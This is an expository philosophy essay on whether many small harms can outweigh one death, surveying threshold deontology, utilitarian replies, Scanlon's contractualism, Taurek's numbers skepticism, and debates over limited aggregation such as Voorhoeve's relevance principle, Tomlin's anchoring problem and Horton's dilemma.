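If side constraints are absolute, nobody may torture one innocent person even to save a million others from a nuclear bomb. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks they may. In his view, which he calls threshold deontology, it is wrong to kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but permissible, and perhaps obligatory, to save a large enough number.

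*Deontology and the Arbitrary* uses a hostage case to show how hard it is to say how many lives would justify killing someone. Terrorists will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Suppose the murder would be wrong if it saved one hostage but permissible if it saved 400. If it becomes permissible at 27, it is hard to see what fact about the twenty-seventh hostage could explain why. Saying that a wise person would judge each case doesn't help unless there are considerations for that person to weigh. The paper compares this with breaking the speed limit to get someone with a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about when speeding is justified, but both the limit and the excuse concern saving lives. The wrongness of murder is supposed to be independent of its results, so it is unclear how to weigh it against them.

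The legal philosopher Larry Alexander presses this objection against Moore. According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he worries that deontologists add thresholds arbitrarily, only to escape devastating counterexamples. Thresholds can also have odd results. If the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger, torturing someone to save them is wrong, but it becomes permissible if one more person enters the danger zone.

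Vagueness would explain why nobody can name the exact threshold, but not why it lies in the hundreds rather than the millions. A better reply is that duties differ in strength, and a threshold may express how strong a duty is. Breaking a promise to meet for lunch takes much less to justify than breaking someone's arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a sliding-scale version, in which worse wrongs have higher thresholds. This makes thresholds seem less ad hoc. Utilitarians have a similar problem, since they can't say exactly how many headaches equal a death, though they do think both belong on one scale.

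Whether threshold deontology permits killing one person to prevent headaches depends more on which harms count toward the threshold than on how high the threshold is. Suppose that killing one person becomes permissible when it prevents something as bad as a thousand deaths, and that ten million headaches are as bad as one death. Then ten billion headaches reach the threshold. Raising the threshold to a million deaths raises the number of headaches only to ten trillion. So if all harms count, threshold deontology permits killing one person to prevent enough headaches, just as utilitarianism does.

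Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, notes that on Moore's view it matters especially whether an act averts something horrible or merely makes people quite well off. This is a reason to exclude cups of coffee. Headaches are harder to classify because they are harms but hardly horrible. A threshold deontologist could count only harms that are serious enough compared with death, so that preventing a million deaths could justify a killing but preventing any number of headaches could not. Defenders of limited aggregation need a similar line, and both must say where between headaches and death it falls.

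### Utilitarian replies

Many utilitarians reply that killing people for the general good would have terrible side effects. If doctors killed patients for their organs, sick people would stay away from hospitals. That is an excellent reason not to do it in reality, but Norcross's case contains only one death and a vast number of headaches. Adding widespread fear changes the case, and enough further headaches would outweigh the fear too. Nozick asks whether a utilitarian could kill people painlessly in the night without announcing it first. He adds that if murder is wrong only because it worries potential victims, it is hard to say what they are worried about.

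The English philosopher R. M. Hare gave a subtler answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as never killing the innocent, because they are too biased and ignorant to calculate well. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. Hare thought that a well-brought-up person would be horrified at the idea of killing for the greater good, and that utilitarians should be glad of this. He saw little reason to trust our intuitions in bizarre cases, since we learn them from ordinary life.

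This may explain why trading a life to prevent headaches sounds so terrible, and it gives utilitarians a good reason to want people to refuse such trades. But it does not make the killing wrong in the case Norcross describes. Hare imagined an "archangel" with complete knowledge and no bias, who could always think at the critical level. An archangel who was certain that the headaches were worse than the death would kill to prevent them.

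Rule utilitarianism can give a different verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists assess rules by their results and judge acts only by whether they conform to the best rules. If a strict ban on killing innocent people has better results than a ban with exceptions, the killing is wrong even in the stipulated case, where it would do more good. But the best rules depend on what the world is like. If such choices came up often and people could recognize them reliably, a rule that allowed killing to prevent enormous numbers of headaches might do better. A rule utilitarian would then have to permit the killing.

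Norcross has defended scalar utilitarianism, most fully in *Morality by Degrees* (2020). On this view, morality ranks acts from better to worse, but at the most basic level it doesn't divide them into right and wrong or say what anyone must do. Giving $1,000 to famine relief is better than giving $900, but no amount need count as enough to fulfill a duty. A scalar utilitarian can therefore deny that anyone has a duty to kill to relieve headaches. But the view still implies that, if there are enough headaches, killing is better than refusing to kill, and critics can challenge that claim instead.

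## What does contractualism say when one person faces millions?

Fred, who passes a drowning baby on his way to deliver a headache cure, would violate none of Nozick's natural rights by walking on. Contractualists have another explanation of why he must stop. They think people should act in ways they can justify to each person affected. Nobody in the town could object to an hour's headache as strongly as someone could object, on the baby's behalf, to its drowning.

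The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave contractualism its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his account, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. A principle here is a general claim about which reasons are good enough for acting in a certain way. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains how to apply the test. We imagine the lives people would lead if everyone adopted a set of principles, and consider what burdens each person would bear. Someone can reasonably reject the set if there is an alternative to which nobody has an equally serious objection. The test doesn't depend on what people would actually accept, because a self-sacrificing person might accept principles that treat her very badly.

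Contractualism lets people reject a principle only for personal reasons. A person can object to pain, poverty or unfair treatment in her own life, but not to a low total of welfare. Derek Parfit named this rule the Individualist Restriction. Under it, a million people with headaches each have a mild objection, and those objections don't combine into a severe one.

### Jones and the World Cup

In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Nobody can free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, and millions are watching a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits.

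A utilitarian compares Jones's total pain with the viewers' total enjoyment. Suppose a minute of his pain is as bad as a thousand minutes of watching are good. An hour of pain then matches 60,000 minutes of watching. Each viewer would miss fifteen minutes, so 4,000 viewers are enough to balance his pain. If the pain is a million times as bad as watching is good, it takes four million viewers, a small audience for a World Cup match.

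Scanlon compared individuals' objections one at a time. Jones can object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. Having a hundred million viewers doesn't make any one viewer's objection stronger. So Jones can reasonably reject a principle that lets the match continue, and nobody can reasonably reject one that requires his rescue. Scanlon gave no weight to the sum of the viewers' enjoyment because "there is no individual who enjoys these benefits".

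Like a defender of side constraints, a contractualist can accept that the outcome would be better if Jones stayed where he was. Zhang allows that Norcross's sequence from death to headaches may show that enough headaches are worse than a death. He denies only that we should therefore let someone die to prevent them.

The example mixes two issues, since Jones is in pain while the viewers would only lose some fun. In a comment on Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), a joking blog post about the case, one reader suggests that people side with Jones partly because they think preventing harm matters more than providing benefits. If the rescue would instead give each viewer a mild headache, most people would probably still rescue Jones, so the difference between harms and benefits probably can't fully explain their judgement.

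### Five lives against one

Comparing people one by one is a problem when their objections are equally strong. Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks, with one stranger on the first and five on the second. A lifeboat can reach only one rock in time, and anyone on the other will die. Comparing the one stranger with each of the five gives five ties and no reason to save the five.

Some philosophers accept this result. In *Should the Numbers Count*, Taurek wrote that he found it hard to understand why the deaths of five innocent people should be worse than the death of one, and hard to reconcile this view with other things people believe. If David needed the whole dose of a drug that could otherwise save the five, and Taurek knew and liked him, Taurek might well give it all to David.

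Parfit set out another of Taurek's arguments, about two strangers called X and Y. If Y could save either his own arm or X's life, he would do nothing wrong by saving his arm. Taurek also assumes that a bystander has the same duties here as Y. If so, a bystander can't be obliged to save X's life rather than Y's arm. This assumption is the weak point. Most people think that Y may save the arm because it is his own, and a bystander doesn't have that excuse. Similarly, Taurek's friendship with David might excuse him, but not a stranger, from saving the five.

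Taurek proposed tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000) explains that, on this view, equal concern and respect require giving everyone the same nonzero chance of rescue. A policy of saving the greater number gives the one person no chance. Tossing a coin gives all six an even chance, but saves three people on average rather than five.

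Lawlor (2006) says in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* that people have typically argued as if the only choices were to save the greater number or to toss a coin. The English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had already suggested in *Who Is Wronged?* (1967) that a rescuer who simply goes to the one person instead of the five wrongs nobody, because none of the five can say that he in particular had a claim to the boat. Her question is especially awkward for contractualists, who think an act is wrong if the agent can't justify it to some particular person.

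### Breaking the tie

Scanlon thought it clearly wrong not to save the greater number, and in 1998 he tried to explain why without adding up people's claims. Suppose a rescuer can reach only one of two rocks, with A on one and B and C on the other. If C were not there, A and B would have equal claims, and the rescuer could save either. If the rescuer may still choose either rock once C is there, C can object that her presence made no difference, although her life has the same moral significance as anyone else's. Her claim should therefore break the tie in favor of saving her and B.

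To cover unequal harms, Scanlon suggested that harms fall into broad categories of seriousness. Paralysis is close enough to death that several people's claims to avoid it can tie with one person's claim to live, and one more such claim can break the tie. A headache isn't "relevant" to a death, so no number of claims to avoid headaches can create or break a tie.

Otsuka objected that this argument relies on the claim of a group. B's claim ties with A's, and so does C's. Only B and C together outweigh A, and a complaint they have only together is not a personal reason for either of them. Zhang adds that C's presence could make a difference without deciding who is saved, since a lottery could give B and C a two-thirds chance of rescue and A a one-third chance. He also points out that C's complaint about making no difference would be no stronger if she were one of a billion people left to die.

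Others kept the idea that equal claims can balance but dropped the complaint about making no difference. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, compares balancing with tie-breaking in reply to critics such as Otsuka. On a balancing account, a rescuer pairs off equal claims on opposite sides and acts on those left over. If five people are on one side and three on the other, two claims remain. Rahul Kumar described the paired claims as "neutralizing" each other, but Kamm prefers to say that they are balanced, because the death of a person whose claim has been matched is still a reason to save them.

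Balancing works for groups of any size, but it doesn't explain why the leftover claim should decide, because the person who has it is no worse off than the people on the other rock. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, tries to avoid this problem by starting from the claim that everyone with something at stake should have a say in the rescue decision. He argues that this favors the larger group without giving several people's interests any greater combined weight.

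### Parfit's case for letting groups object

Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, argues that Scanlon misunderstood where utilitarians go wrong about Jones. In his view, their mistake is to ignore how benefits and burdens are distributed, and counting people is no mistake at all. He gives two cases in which doctors must choose between treatments:

| | No treatment | Treat Jack alone | Other treatment |
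|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Jack lives to 30, the others to 70 | Everyone lives to 70 | Jack lives to 30, the others to 75 |
| Case Two | Everyone lives to 30 | Jack lives to 70, the others to 30 | Everyone lives to 35 |

In both cases Jack could gain 40 years and nobody else could gain more than five. If we compare people one by one, Jack should get his 40 years in both, even when there are a million others. In Case One this is fairly plausible if there are about twenty others, because Jack would die much younger than they would. In Case Two it is clearly wrong. Parfit would give everyone the five years there even if there were only six others. The seven people would gain 35 years in total, less than Jack would gain alone, but the benefit would go to more people who would otherwise die young.

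Parfit concludes that Scanlon should drop the Individualist Restriction. Each person in the larger group could then object on behalf of the whole group, and the worse off people were, the stronger their grounds for objecting would be.

Case Two is a powerful objection to looking only at the largest individual stake. Parfit agrees that leaving Jones in pain would be unacceptable, but his remedy doesn't protect Jones. As with prioritarianism, giving extra weight to the worse off only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh him. Parfit does mention that the others in Case Two gain "significant amounts" of five years each. If he meant that only significant benefits add up, he too needs to explain which benefits are significant.

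### Zhang's individualist solution

Zhang keeps the restriction and argues that it allows more than people think. The restriction prevents us from appealing to totals when we justify a rule for choosing between people, but each person's own reasons might support a rule that requires rescuers to consider how many people they can save.

Zhang first explains why headaches don't count against a life. A man wants a $900 stamp for his collection and would inherit the money if his uncle died. Improving a collection is normally a reason to do things, but Zhang thinks it is no reason to hide the uncle's asthma medicine. He also thinks that a struggling parent who sells a Rembrandt to a buyer who will destroy it may misjudge how valuable it is, while someone who folds one up to steady a wobbly table doesn't understand the kind of value it has. Zhang says that in cases like the stamp and the table,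 the value at stake "disables" the opposing reason, leaving nothing to outweigh. He thinks the value of a life disables the reason to cure someone else's headache, but not the reason to prevent paraplegia.

The second step concerns equal consideration. If a rescuer saves A and lets B and C die, she treats A's life as important enough to give up two others for. B's life is just as important, so she should be even more willing to give up one life for B's. B can therefore complain, on her own behalf, that the rescuer values her life less than A's, and so can C. If B is one of a million people left to die, her complaint is stronger, because the rescuer gave up a million lives for A and would not give up one for her. So Zhang can answer Anscombe that the rescuer wrongs every member of the larger group.

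When the harms are unequal, Zhang thinks that what we give up for people should be in proportion to what they have at stake. He gives no figures, but suppose we read this strictly and treat a death as ten times as bad as a case of paraplegia. If a rescuer saves one life while n people become paraplegic, she gives up n units of value for someone with a stake of 10, so she should be willing to give up n ÷ 10 units for someone with a stake of 1. Saving the n people would have meant giving up one life, or 10 units, so they can complain only if n ÷ 10 is more than 10, that is, if there are more than 100 of them. A utilitarian would save them if there were more than 10. On this reading, the number of people matters, but one life gets much more protection than under simple addition.

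Critics can resist both steps. B's complaint depends on the assumption that two deaths are a greater loss than one, which Taurek doubted. Without that assumption, the rescuer gave up no more for A than she would have given up for B. Against the claim about disabling, a utilitarian can say that a headache is still a reason in a matter of life and death, though a very weak one. Zhang considers a version of the stamp case in which the nephew has medicine for only one of two sick relatives, and thinks it would still be objectionable for him to count the stamp. But this is objectionable partly because he would be counting his own gain, and someone who cures strangers' headaches gains nothing.

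### Scanlon changes his mind

Scanlon has since revised his theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a draft he presented at New York University in October 2025, he writes that his earlier treatment of numbers was mistaken. He had seen the problem as a conflict between contractualism and common sense. He now thinks that ignoring numbers also conflicts with contractualism, which requires principles that take everyone's reasons into account. His old method compared each objector's reason with only the strongest single reason on the other side and ignored the rest.

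Scanlon still holds that a person can reject a principle only for a personal reason of her own, but he now thinks she must consider more before rejecting it. He compares this to a father deciding whether to stay late and revise a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Together these may be enough to send him home, even if neither would be enough alone. Similarly, the lone stranger on the rock has to consider five people's reasons against rejecting a principle that would save them. Because one person is considering all five, they add up as his other reasons do.

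Scanlon draws on Kamm and Kumar to explain how the five defeat the stranger's objection. The stranger's reason to want to live is counterbalanced by the equal reason of one of the five. He has nothing left to set against the other four, so it would be unreasonable for him to reject the principle.

This shows that the rescuer may save the five. To show that she must, Scanlon has to find someone in the larger group who could reject a principle that lets her save the smaller one. He works through a case with W, X, Y and Z on one rock and A, B and C on the other:

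1. W has a personal reason to reject a principle that permits saving the three, because she would die. She can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z, which aren't hers.
2. The reasons of A, B and C all count against rejecting it, and these do add up. So far, W faces three reasons with only one of her own.
3. But if W's rock gets the boat, X, Y and Z will live too. This lowers the cost of rejecting the principle, because their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C.
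4. Nothing is now left to oppose W's own reason, so she can reasonably reject the principle.

X, Y and Z can each make the same argument, so a rescuer who saves the three wrongs all four of the others. A has no such argument against saving the four, because the reasons to save A, B and C counterbalance the reasons to save only three of the four, leaving one reason unbalanced.

Scanlon admits that, surprisingly, this means reasons against rejecting a principle add up, while different people's reasons for rejecting it do not. He also expects some readers to find the argument convoluted. But he thinks it explains how other people on the rock can help W without making her own death any worse for her, since their presence weakens the case against her insisting on rescue.

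Counterbalancing alone doesn't help Jones, because if some number of viewers could counterbalance his pain, a large enough audience would defeat his objection. Scanlon therefore adds that reasons count only if they are relevant to the decision, and that relevance depends on more than how serious a harm is.

Scanlon starts with the strongest version of the viewers' case, in which the television company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and some may have paid for it. Such assurances normally bind the company, but like promises, they have exceptions when someone badly needs help, and Scanlon thinks Jones's pain is clearly one. The company then no longer owes any viewer an uninterrupted match, so there are no obligations to add up. He argues that if Jones's pain takes priority over an assurance viewers paid for, it also takes priority over the mere enjoyment of unrelated strangers.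 The size of the audience still matters to other decisions. When the transmitter needs routine maintenance, the company should choose a time when few people are watching.

### What Scanlon leaves unsolved

The argument about the two rocks works because everyone there has the same thing at stake. To compare a death with many cases of paraplegia, we would need to know how many of the lesser harms counterbalance the greater one. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. Utilitarians face a similar difficulty, and they need to place every pleasure and pain on a single scale. His theory needs only judgements about whether one reason is sufficient given certain others. But he is unsure whether even these are moral judgements that contractualism can't supply.

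He has the same worry about relevance, which he calls "broadly speaking a moral question". Contractualism is supposed to explain what we owe people by looking at their reasons. If we must decide what we owe the viewers before we can know whether their reasons count, the explanation could be circular. Scanlon thinks this is harmless as long as contractualism can itself settle which reasons are relevant, and he believes it can when a company has given an assurance. He concedes that it may not always be able to, in which case it explains less.

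Even the assurance case is open to doubt. If reasons add up only once we know they are relevant, we have to decide, before we count the viewers, whether Jones's pain releases the company. A utilitarian could agree that it releases the company from its obligation to one viewer, or to a thousand, but deny that it does so for a hundred million. Scanlon has to reply that the number of viewers makes no difference at this stage, which is what the two sides disagree about.

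### How much still separates the two theories?

Scanlon accepts that his revision narrows the gap with utilitarianism. It may narrow it further than the asymmetry suggests. Suppose, as he does not, that every relevant reason has a numerical strength and that these strengths add up. Let S be the total on the larger side, T the total on the smaller side, and r the strength of one person's reason on the larger side. The other people on her side have reasons totaling S − r, so the cost of her rejecting a principle that favors the smaller side is:

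T − (S − r) = r − (S − T)

This is always less than r, because S is greater than T. Everyone on the larger side can therefore reject the principle, and Scanlon's test always favors the side with the larger total. If ten cases of paraplegia counterbalance a death, any one of eleven people facing paraplegia can point out that the other ten already counterbalance the death. The asymmetry affects who has the complaint but never which side should get the boat.

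The theories still disagree about why the rescuer should go to the larger group. A utilitarian would say that doing so produces more total welfare, while Scanlon would say that she can justify this choice to each person. He argues that people have good reason to want to live with others on terms they can justify to each other, and that this gives them a better reason to accept morality's demands than the aim of maximising total welfare does.

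Counting numbers also brings back the problem of the surgeon, since a healthy patient's reason to live is now weighed against the equal reasons of the five people who need organs. Scanlon doesn't discuss that case in the paper, but he discusses a milder one of Parfit's, in which Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. If only these effects mattered, Grey would apparently have to give up the organ. Scanlon replies that we should consider what living under such a requirement would be like. Nobody could count on keeping their organs, and even White would have to pass on his new one if someone else would benefit more.

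The same concern for security could protect the surgeon's patient. Rule utilitarians can also appeal to security, but they must explain why anyone should keep to a rule when breaking it would do more good. Scanlon can explain this because on his theory the rule isn't merely a means to good results. The patient can object to any principle that allows surgeons such exceptions, since it would take away security he has strong reason to want.

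In cases like Jones's, the disagreement about what to do depends on whether a stranger's brief enjoyment is relevant when someone else is in agony. Scanlon notes that utilitarians could also ignore some increases in happiness, but that the aim of maximising happiness gives them no obvious reason to. His own theory gives a reason only if we already agree that we needn't consider such enjoyment. If the viewers' enjoyment did count, and enough of it could counterbalance an hour of agony, then under Scanlon's revised theory we would also leave Jones in the transmitter room until the match was over.

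## Can aggregation be limited to harms of similar size?

Scanlon concedes that contractualism may not always be able to settle which reasons are relevant. Defenders of limited aggregation have proposed tests of relevance, which are meant to ensure that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could.

### Which claims count

The most influential proposal is Aggregate Relevant Claims, which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve set out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). It has five clauses:

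1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. People's claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
5. One should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, with each claim weighted by its strength.

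Suppose that a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 10, and a claim to avoid a headache 0.00001. Eleven cases of paraplegia then outweigh one death. Without clause 4, more than ten million headaches would also outweigh it. The headaches add nothing to the sum under clause 4 if the cutoff is anywhere between headaches and paraplegia.

Voorhoeve, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, bases the cutoff for relevant claims on how far people may favor themselves. Suppose a woman can use her own money to save either herself from paraplegia or a stranger from death. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but she isn't morally required to do it. Her claim is therefore relevant when an official has to choose between her and the stranger. If she could only spare herself a headache, she would have to save the stranger. She couldn't complain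 if the official did the same, so her claim to be spared the headache is irrelevant.

This test may count harms as relevant that some defenders would consider too small. Perhaps morality doesn't require anyone to give up a finger to save a stranger's life. If so, lost fingers are relevant to a death under this test, and enough of them can outweigh it.

Schönherr objects that the test begs the question. The woman may not simply cure her own headache and let the stranger die, but it doesn't follow that her headache should count for nothing. It could count in proportion to its size, for example by giving her a tiny chance of winning a very unequal lottery. In a doctoral thesis, Van Gils replies that the test is only supposed to identify irrelevant claims, and that a separate argument must show why we should ignore them. He suggests that people need an efficient rule they can teach and follow.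 But utilitarians already agree that one headache matters less than one life. They disagree with their critics about whether enough headaches could matter more, and a rule's convenience is a weak reason to say that they couldn't.

Frances Kamm had earlier defended a Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, on which some gains and losses are too small to affect a decision when other people have much more at stake. Suppose a rescuer can either save one stranger or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not break the tie. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits her with first outlining the position that Voorhoeve developed. She explains it in terms of respect, and she requires a harm to be more serious than he does before it can count against a death. According to Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), she thinks it would be disrespectful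 to let someone die to help people facing paraplegia, but not to help people facing quadriplegia.

Victor Tadros, like Zhang, says that a strong claim can disable a weak one. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, points out that whether a claim is disabled depends on the alternative. Curing a headache may be a reason to choose an option over one that saves a finger, but no reason at all to choose it over one that saves a life.

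Any cutoff also brings back the problem of small steps. If claims must have a strength of at least 5 to count against a death, twenty claims of strength 5.1 outweigh the death, but no number of claims of strength 4.9 do. Alec Walen has suggested that a claim's weight falls gradually as it becomes weaker relative to the competing claim, and reaches zero at the cutoff. It would then take many more claims of strength 5.1 to outweigh the death, but some finite number would still be enough, while no number of claims just below the cutoff would be.

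### When there are three options

Voorhoeve considers a case in which a lost finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. He supposes that 1,000 cases of paraplegia outweigh a death, and that a billion lost fingers outweigh 1,000 cases of paraplegia. His principle then gives these results:

| Harms the official can prevent | What the official should prevent |
|---|---|
| One death, or 1,000 cases of paraplegia | The paraplegia |
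| 1,000 cases of paraplegia, or a billion lost fingers | The lost fingers |
| One death, or a billion lost fingers | The death |
| Any one of the three | The paraplegia |

The choices between two options form a cycle. Voorhoeve's principle is only about what to do, not which outcome is better, so the cycle does not imply that "better than" is intransitive, which would be a serious problem. Tomlin points out that even utilitarian choices can form a cycle. Suppose a judge can give a prize to A, B or C. Other people would be happiest if A won, and next happiest if B did, but C would be miserable to lose to A in particular. A utilitarian judge might then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. This is not irrational, because giving the prize to A has different effects when C is the one who loses. Similarly, a defender of Voorhoeve can say that saving fingers while someone dies is a different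 act from saving fingers when nobody's life is at stake.

It is harder to explain why the choice between preventing paraplegia and preventing lost fingers should depend on whether the official could prevent the death, since she won't prevent it in either case. Yet she apparently has to find out whether she could prevent it before she chooses between the other two groups.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality sometimes works this way. Suppose a woman has a spare room and may refuse to house an asylum seeker for a few months because she values her privacy. Then a friend she once promised to put up asks to stay. She may not break the promise just to keep her privacy, but she may break it to house the asylum seeker. So she has a reason to check whether her friend has asked, even if she knows she won't give him the room. Just as the promise rules out living alone, Voorhoeve argues, respect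 for the dying person rules out saving fingers instead of him, but does not rule out preventing paraplegia.

Privitera (2017) points out in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that if the people who would lose a finger withdraw their claims so that the official can save a life, she will prevent the paraplegia instead. They would be giving way for someone who still won't get help, and the paraplegia doesn't take priority over their claims when nobody's life is at stake. Van Gils can't think of a satisfactory answer, and concedes that Voorhoeve's account applies only to choices between two groups. This is a large concession, since governments and hospitals usually have more than two options.

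Mann blames what she calls global relevance, the idea that a claim is relevant either to the whole choice or not at all. (Campbell Brown had already called Voorhoeve's treatment of such choices a "global approach".) She argues instead that a claim is a reason to choose one option over another particular option, so lost fingers still count against paraplegia when someone's life is also at stake. But each of the three options then loses to another, so Mann argues that the official should consider more than which option beats which.

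### The anchoring problem

Limited aggregation also has problems when there are only two groups, if the people in each have different amounts at stake. Hart uses a scale of four harms: death, paraplegia, a lost limb and a lost finger. Two cases of each harm exactly match one case of the next worse harm, so we can give them strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A harm is relevant to another if it is at most two steps below it. Lost limbs therefore count against a death, and lost fingers count against paraplegia but not against a death. (A lost finger is obviously not an eighth as bad as a death, but small numbers make the sums easier to follow.)

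Tomlin noticed that clause 4 of Voorhoeve's principle is ambiguous. The "strongest competing claim" could be the strongest claim on the other side, which Tomlin calls anchoring by competition, or the strongest claim on either side, which he calls anchoring by strength. The difference matters when a person with a weak claim is on the same side as someone with a very strong one. Tomlin's objection to anchoring by competition works as follows on Hart's scale:

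| Side A | Side B | Relevant totals | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| One death | Five lost limbs | 8 against 10 | Side B |
| One death, ten lost fingers | Five lost limbs, ten lost fingers | 18 against 10 | Side A |
| One death, three lost fingers | Five lost limbs, a billion lost fingers | 11 against 10 | Side A |

The lost fingers on side A count because they compete only with lost limbs and fingers, while those on side B don't count because they compete with a death. Adding ten identical claims to each side therefore reverses the decision. The decision also reverses if side A gains three people who would lose a finger and side B gains a billion. This violates what Tomlin calls Equal Consideration for Equal Claims, the principle that equally strong claims should have equal weight in deciding which group to save.

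Anchoring by strength respects that principle but has another strange result. Suppose a lifeboat crew can save either a hundred people from losing a finger or five people from losing a limb. The fingers outweigh the limbs by 100 to 10, so the crew sets off to save the hundred. Then they learn that someone in the larger group is also dying. In Tomlin's version, their ethics advisor tells them to turn the boat around, because the death makes the lost fingers irrelevant. That leaves one death against five lost limbs, or 8 against 10. This violates the Principle of Addition, according to which adding a claim to a group can't make that group less worth saving.

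Voorhoeve's appeal to respect doesn't help here. It might explain why nobody should save fingers instead of a dying man, but the crew was going to save both, and turning back because the man is dying doesn't seem to respect him.

Tomlin also tries more complicated rules. Under one, a claim that is relevant on either side makes all equally strong or stronger claims relevant too. Suppose ten people will each lose a finger unless we let one person die. Lost fingers are not relevant to a death, so we should save the one. But suppose we add to the dying person's side someone who will lose a finger. This new claim competes only with the other lost fingers and is relevant to them. All the lost fingers now count, so the larger group wins, and we let someone die to save ten fingers. Tomlin had accepted limited aggregation based on relevance before he thought of these cases. He now doubts that any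 rule of this kind can satisfy both principles.

### Matching claims

Tadros responded that a claim can be relevant to some of the claims it competes with and not to others. Lost fingers can't help to outweigh a death, but they can still decide a dispute between lesser harms. Van Gils, building on a suggestion by Garrett Cullity, turned this idea into a procedure called Sequential Claims-Matching:

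1. Find the strongest kind of claim. If both sides have claims of this kind, match them one for one and set them aside.
2. If one side has some of these claims left, check whether the other side has enough relevant claims to outweigh them. If it doesn't, help the side with the strongest claims.
3. If it does, match the strongest claims with relevant claims of equal total weight, and set all of these aside.
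4. Repeat the procedure with the remaining claims. If only one side has any left, help that side.

This solves both of Tomlin's main cases. When there are ten lost fingers on each side, the death on side A matches four of the five lost limbs on side B, and two of side A's lost fingers match the fifth. That leaves eight lost fingers on side A and ten on side B, so side B still wins. In the lifeboat case, the death again matches four limbs, and two lost fingers match the fifth. The larger group has 98 lost fingers left, so the boat keeps going.

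A drawback of this procedure is that very small claims can decide matters of life and death. If there is one dying person on each side, and someone on one side also has a sore throat, the two deaths balance and the sore throat determines which side is saved. Kamm's principle would forbid this. Tomlin worries that the fate of hundreds of thousands of people could depend on whether one person has a headache. Van Gils accepts that a defender of the procedure may have to give up Kamm's judgement about ties.

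Claims also rarely match exactly. Suppose one person would lose 50 years of healthy life and three others would lose 20 years each. Two and a half of the smaller claims match the larger one, leaving half a claim. Must a weaker claim on the one person's side be relevant to the whole 20-year claim, or only to the remaining half? Van Gils prefers the second answer. But on that view, a sore throat might be relevant to a serious claim if only a thousandth of that claim remained.

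In *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, Steuwer tries to keep the advantages of matching without letting trivial claims determine who dies. He also starts with the strongest claims and balances them against relevant claims on the other side. But he lets each person with a strong claim veto any type of claim that is irrelevant to hers if considering it would stop her from being saved. The dying person on the side without the sore throat can therefore veto the sore throat, which restores the tie. The dying man in the lifeboat case has no reason to veto the lost fingers, because counting them helps to save him.

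### Two pairings with opposite winners

In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Joe Horton argued that every form of limited aggregation faces a "fatal dilemma". In Hart's version, a hospital can treat everyone in one of two wards. The first has one dying man and a hundred people facing paraplegia. The second has five people who will lose a limb and a thousand who will lose a finger. There are two ways to divide the decision into smaller ones:

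| Comparison | Totals if every harm counted | Which ward wins |
|---|---|---|
| One death or five lost limbs | 8 against 10 | Second |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers | 400 against 1,000 | Second |
| One death or 1,000 lost fingers | 8 against 1,000 | First, because lost fingers are irrelevant to a death |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or five lost limbs | 400 against 10 | First |

The second ward wins the top two comparisons. The first ward wins the bottom two, even though the same patients are in the same wards. Full aggregation avoids this conflict because the thousand lost fingers would outweigh the death. Anti-aggregation avoids it because the first ward would win all four comparisons.

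Suppose the hospital chooses the second ward. If the first ward had held only the dying man and the second only the thousand people losing fingers, the hospital would have saved the man. But when a hundred people facing paraplegia join the first ward and five people facing the loss of a limb join the second, the hospital switches to the second, even though the first gained more patients than the second did and each of them had more at stake. Hart agrees with Horton that this first horn of the dilemma is devastating.

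Sequential matching can lead to this result. The death matches four of the lost limbs. The hundred cases of paraplegia, with a total strength of 400, are then weighed against one lost limb and a thousand lost fingers, with a total of 1,002. All of these are relevant to paraplegia, so the second ward wins. Steuwer's veto prevents this by letting the dying man exclude the lost fingers, because considering them would lead to his death. But Hart argues that Steuwer's view runs into another version of the first horn.

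Hart proposes Match by Closeness, a rule that matches claims with the closest relevant claims wherever possible. The lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, so we match them with two and a half of the hundred cases of paraplegia. No relevant claim is left to match with the death, so the hospital treats the first ward. Hart thinks this is also more respectful to the patients, since it is better to tell someone that she will be paralysed because other people needed help with paralysis than because other people would have lost their fingers.

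This choice lands on the second horn. The second ward won both of the top comparisons, but it loses when we combine them. Hart answers that no limited view can avoid this. Treating the second ward would have gone against both of the bottom comparisons instead. So a defender should avoid the first horn and try to accept the second.

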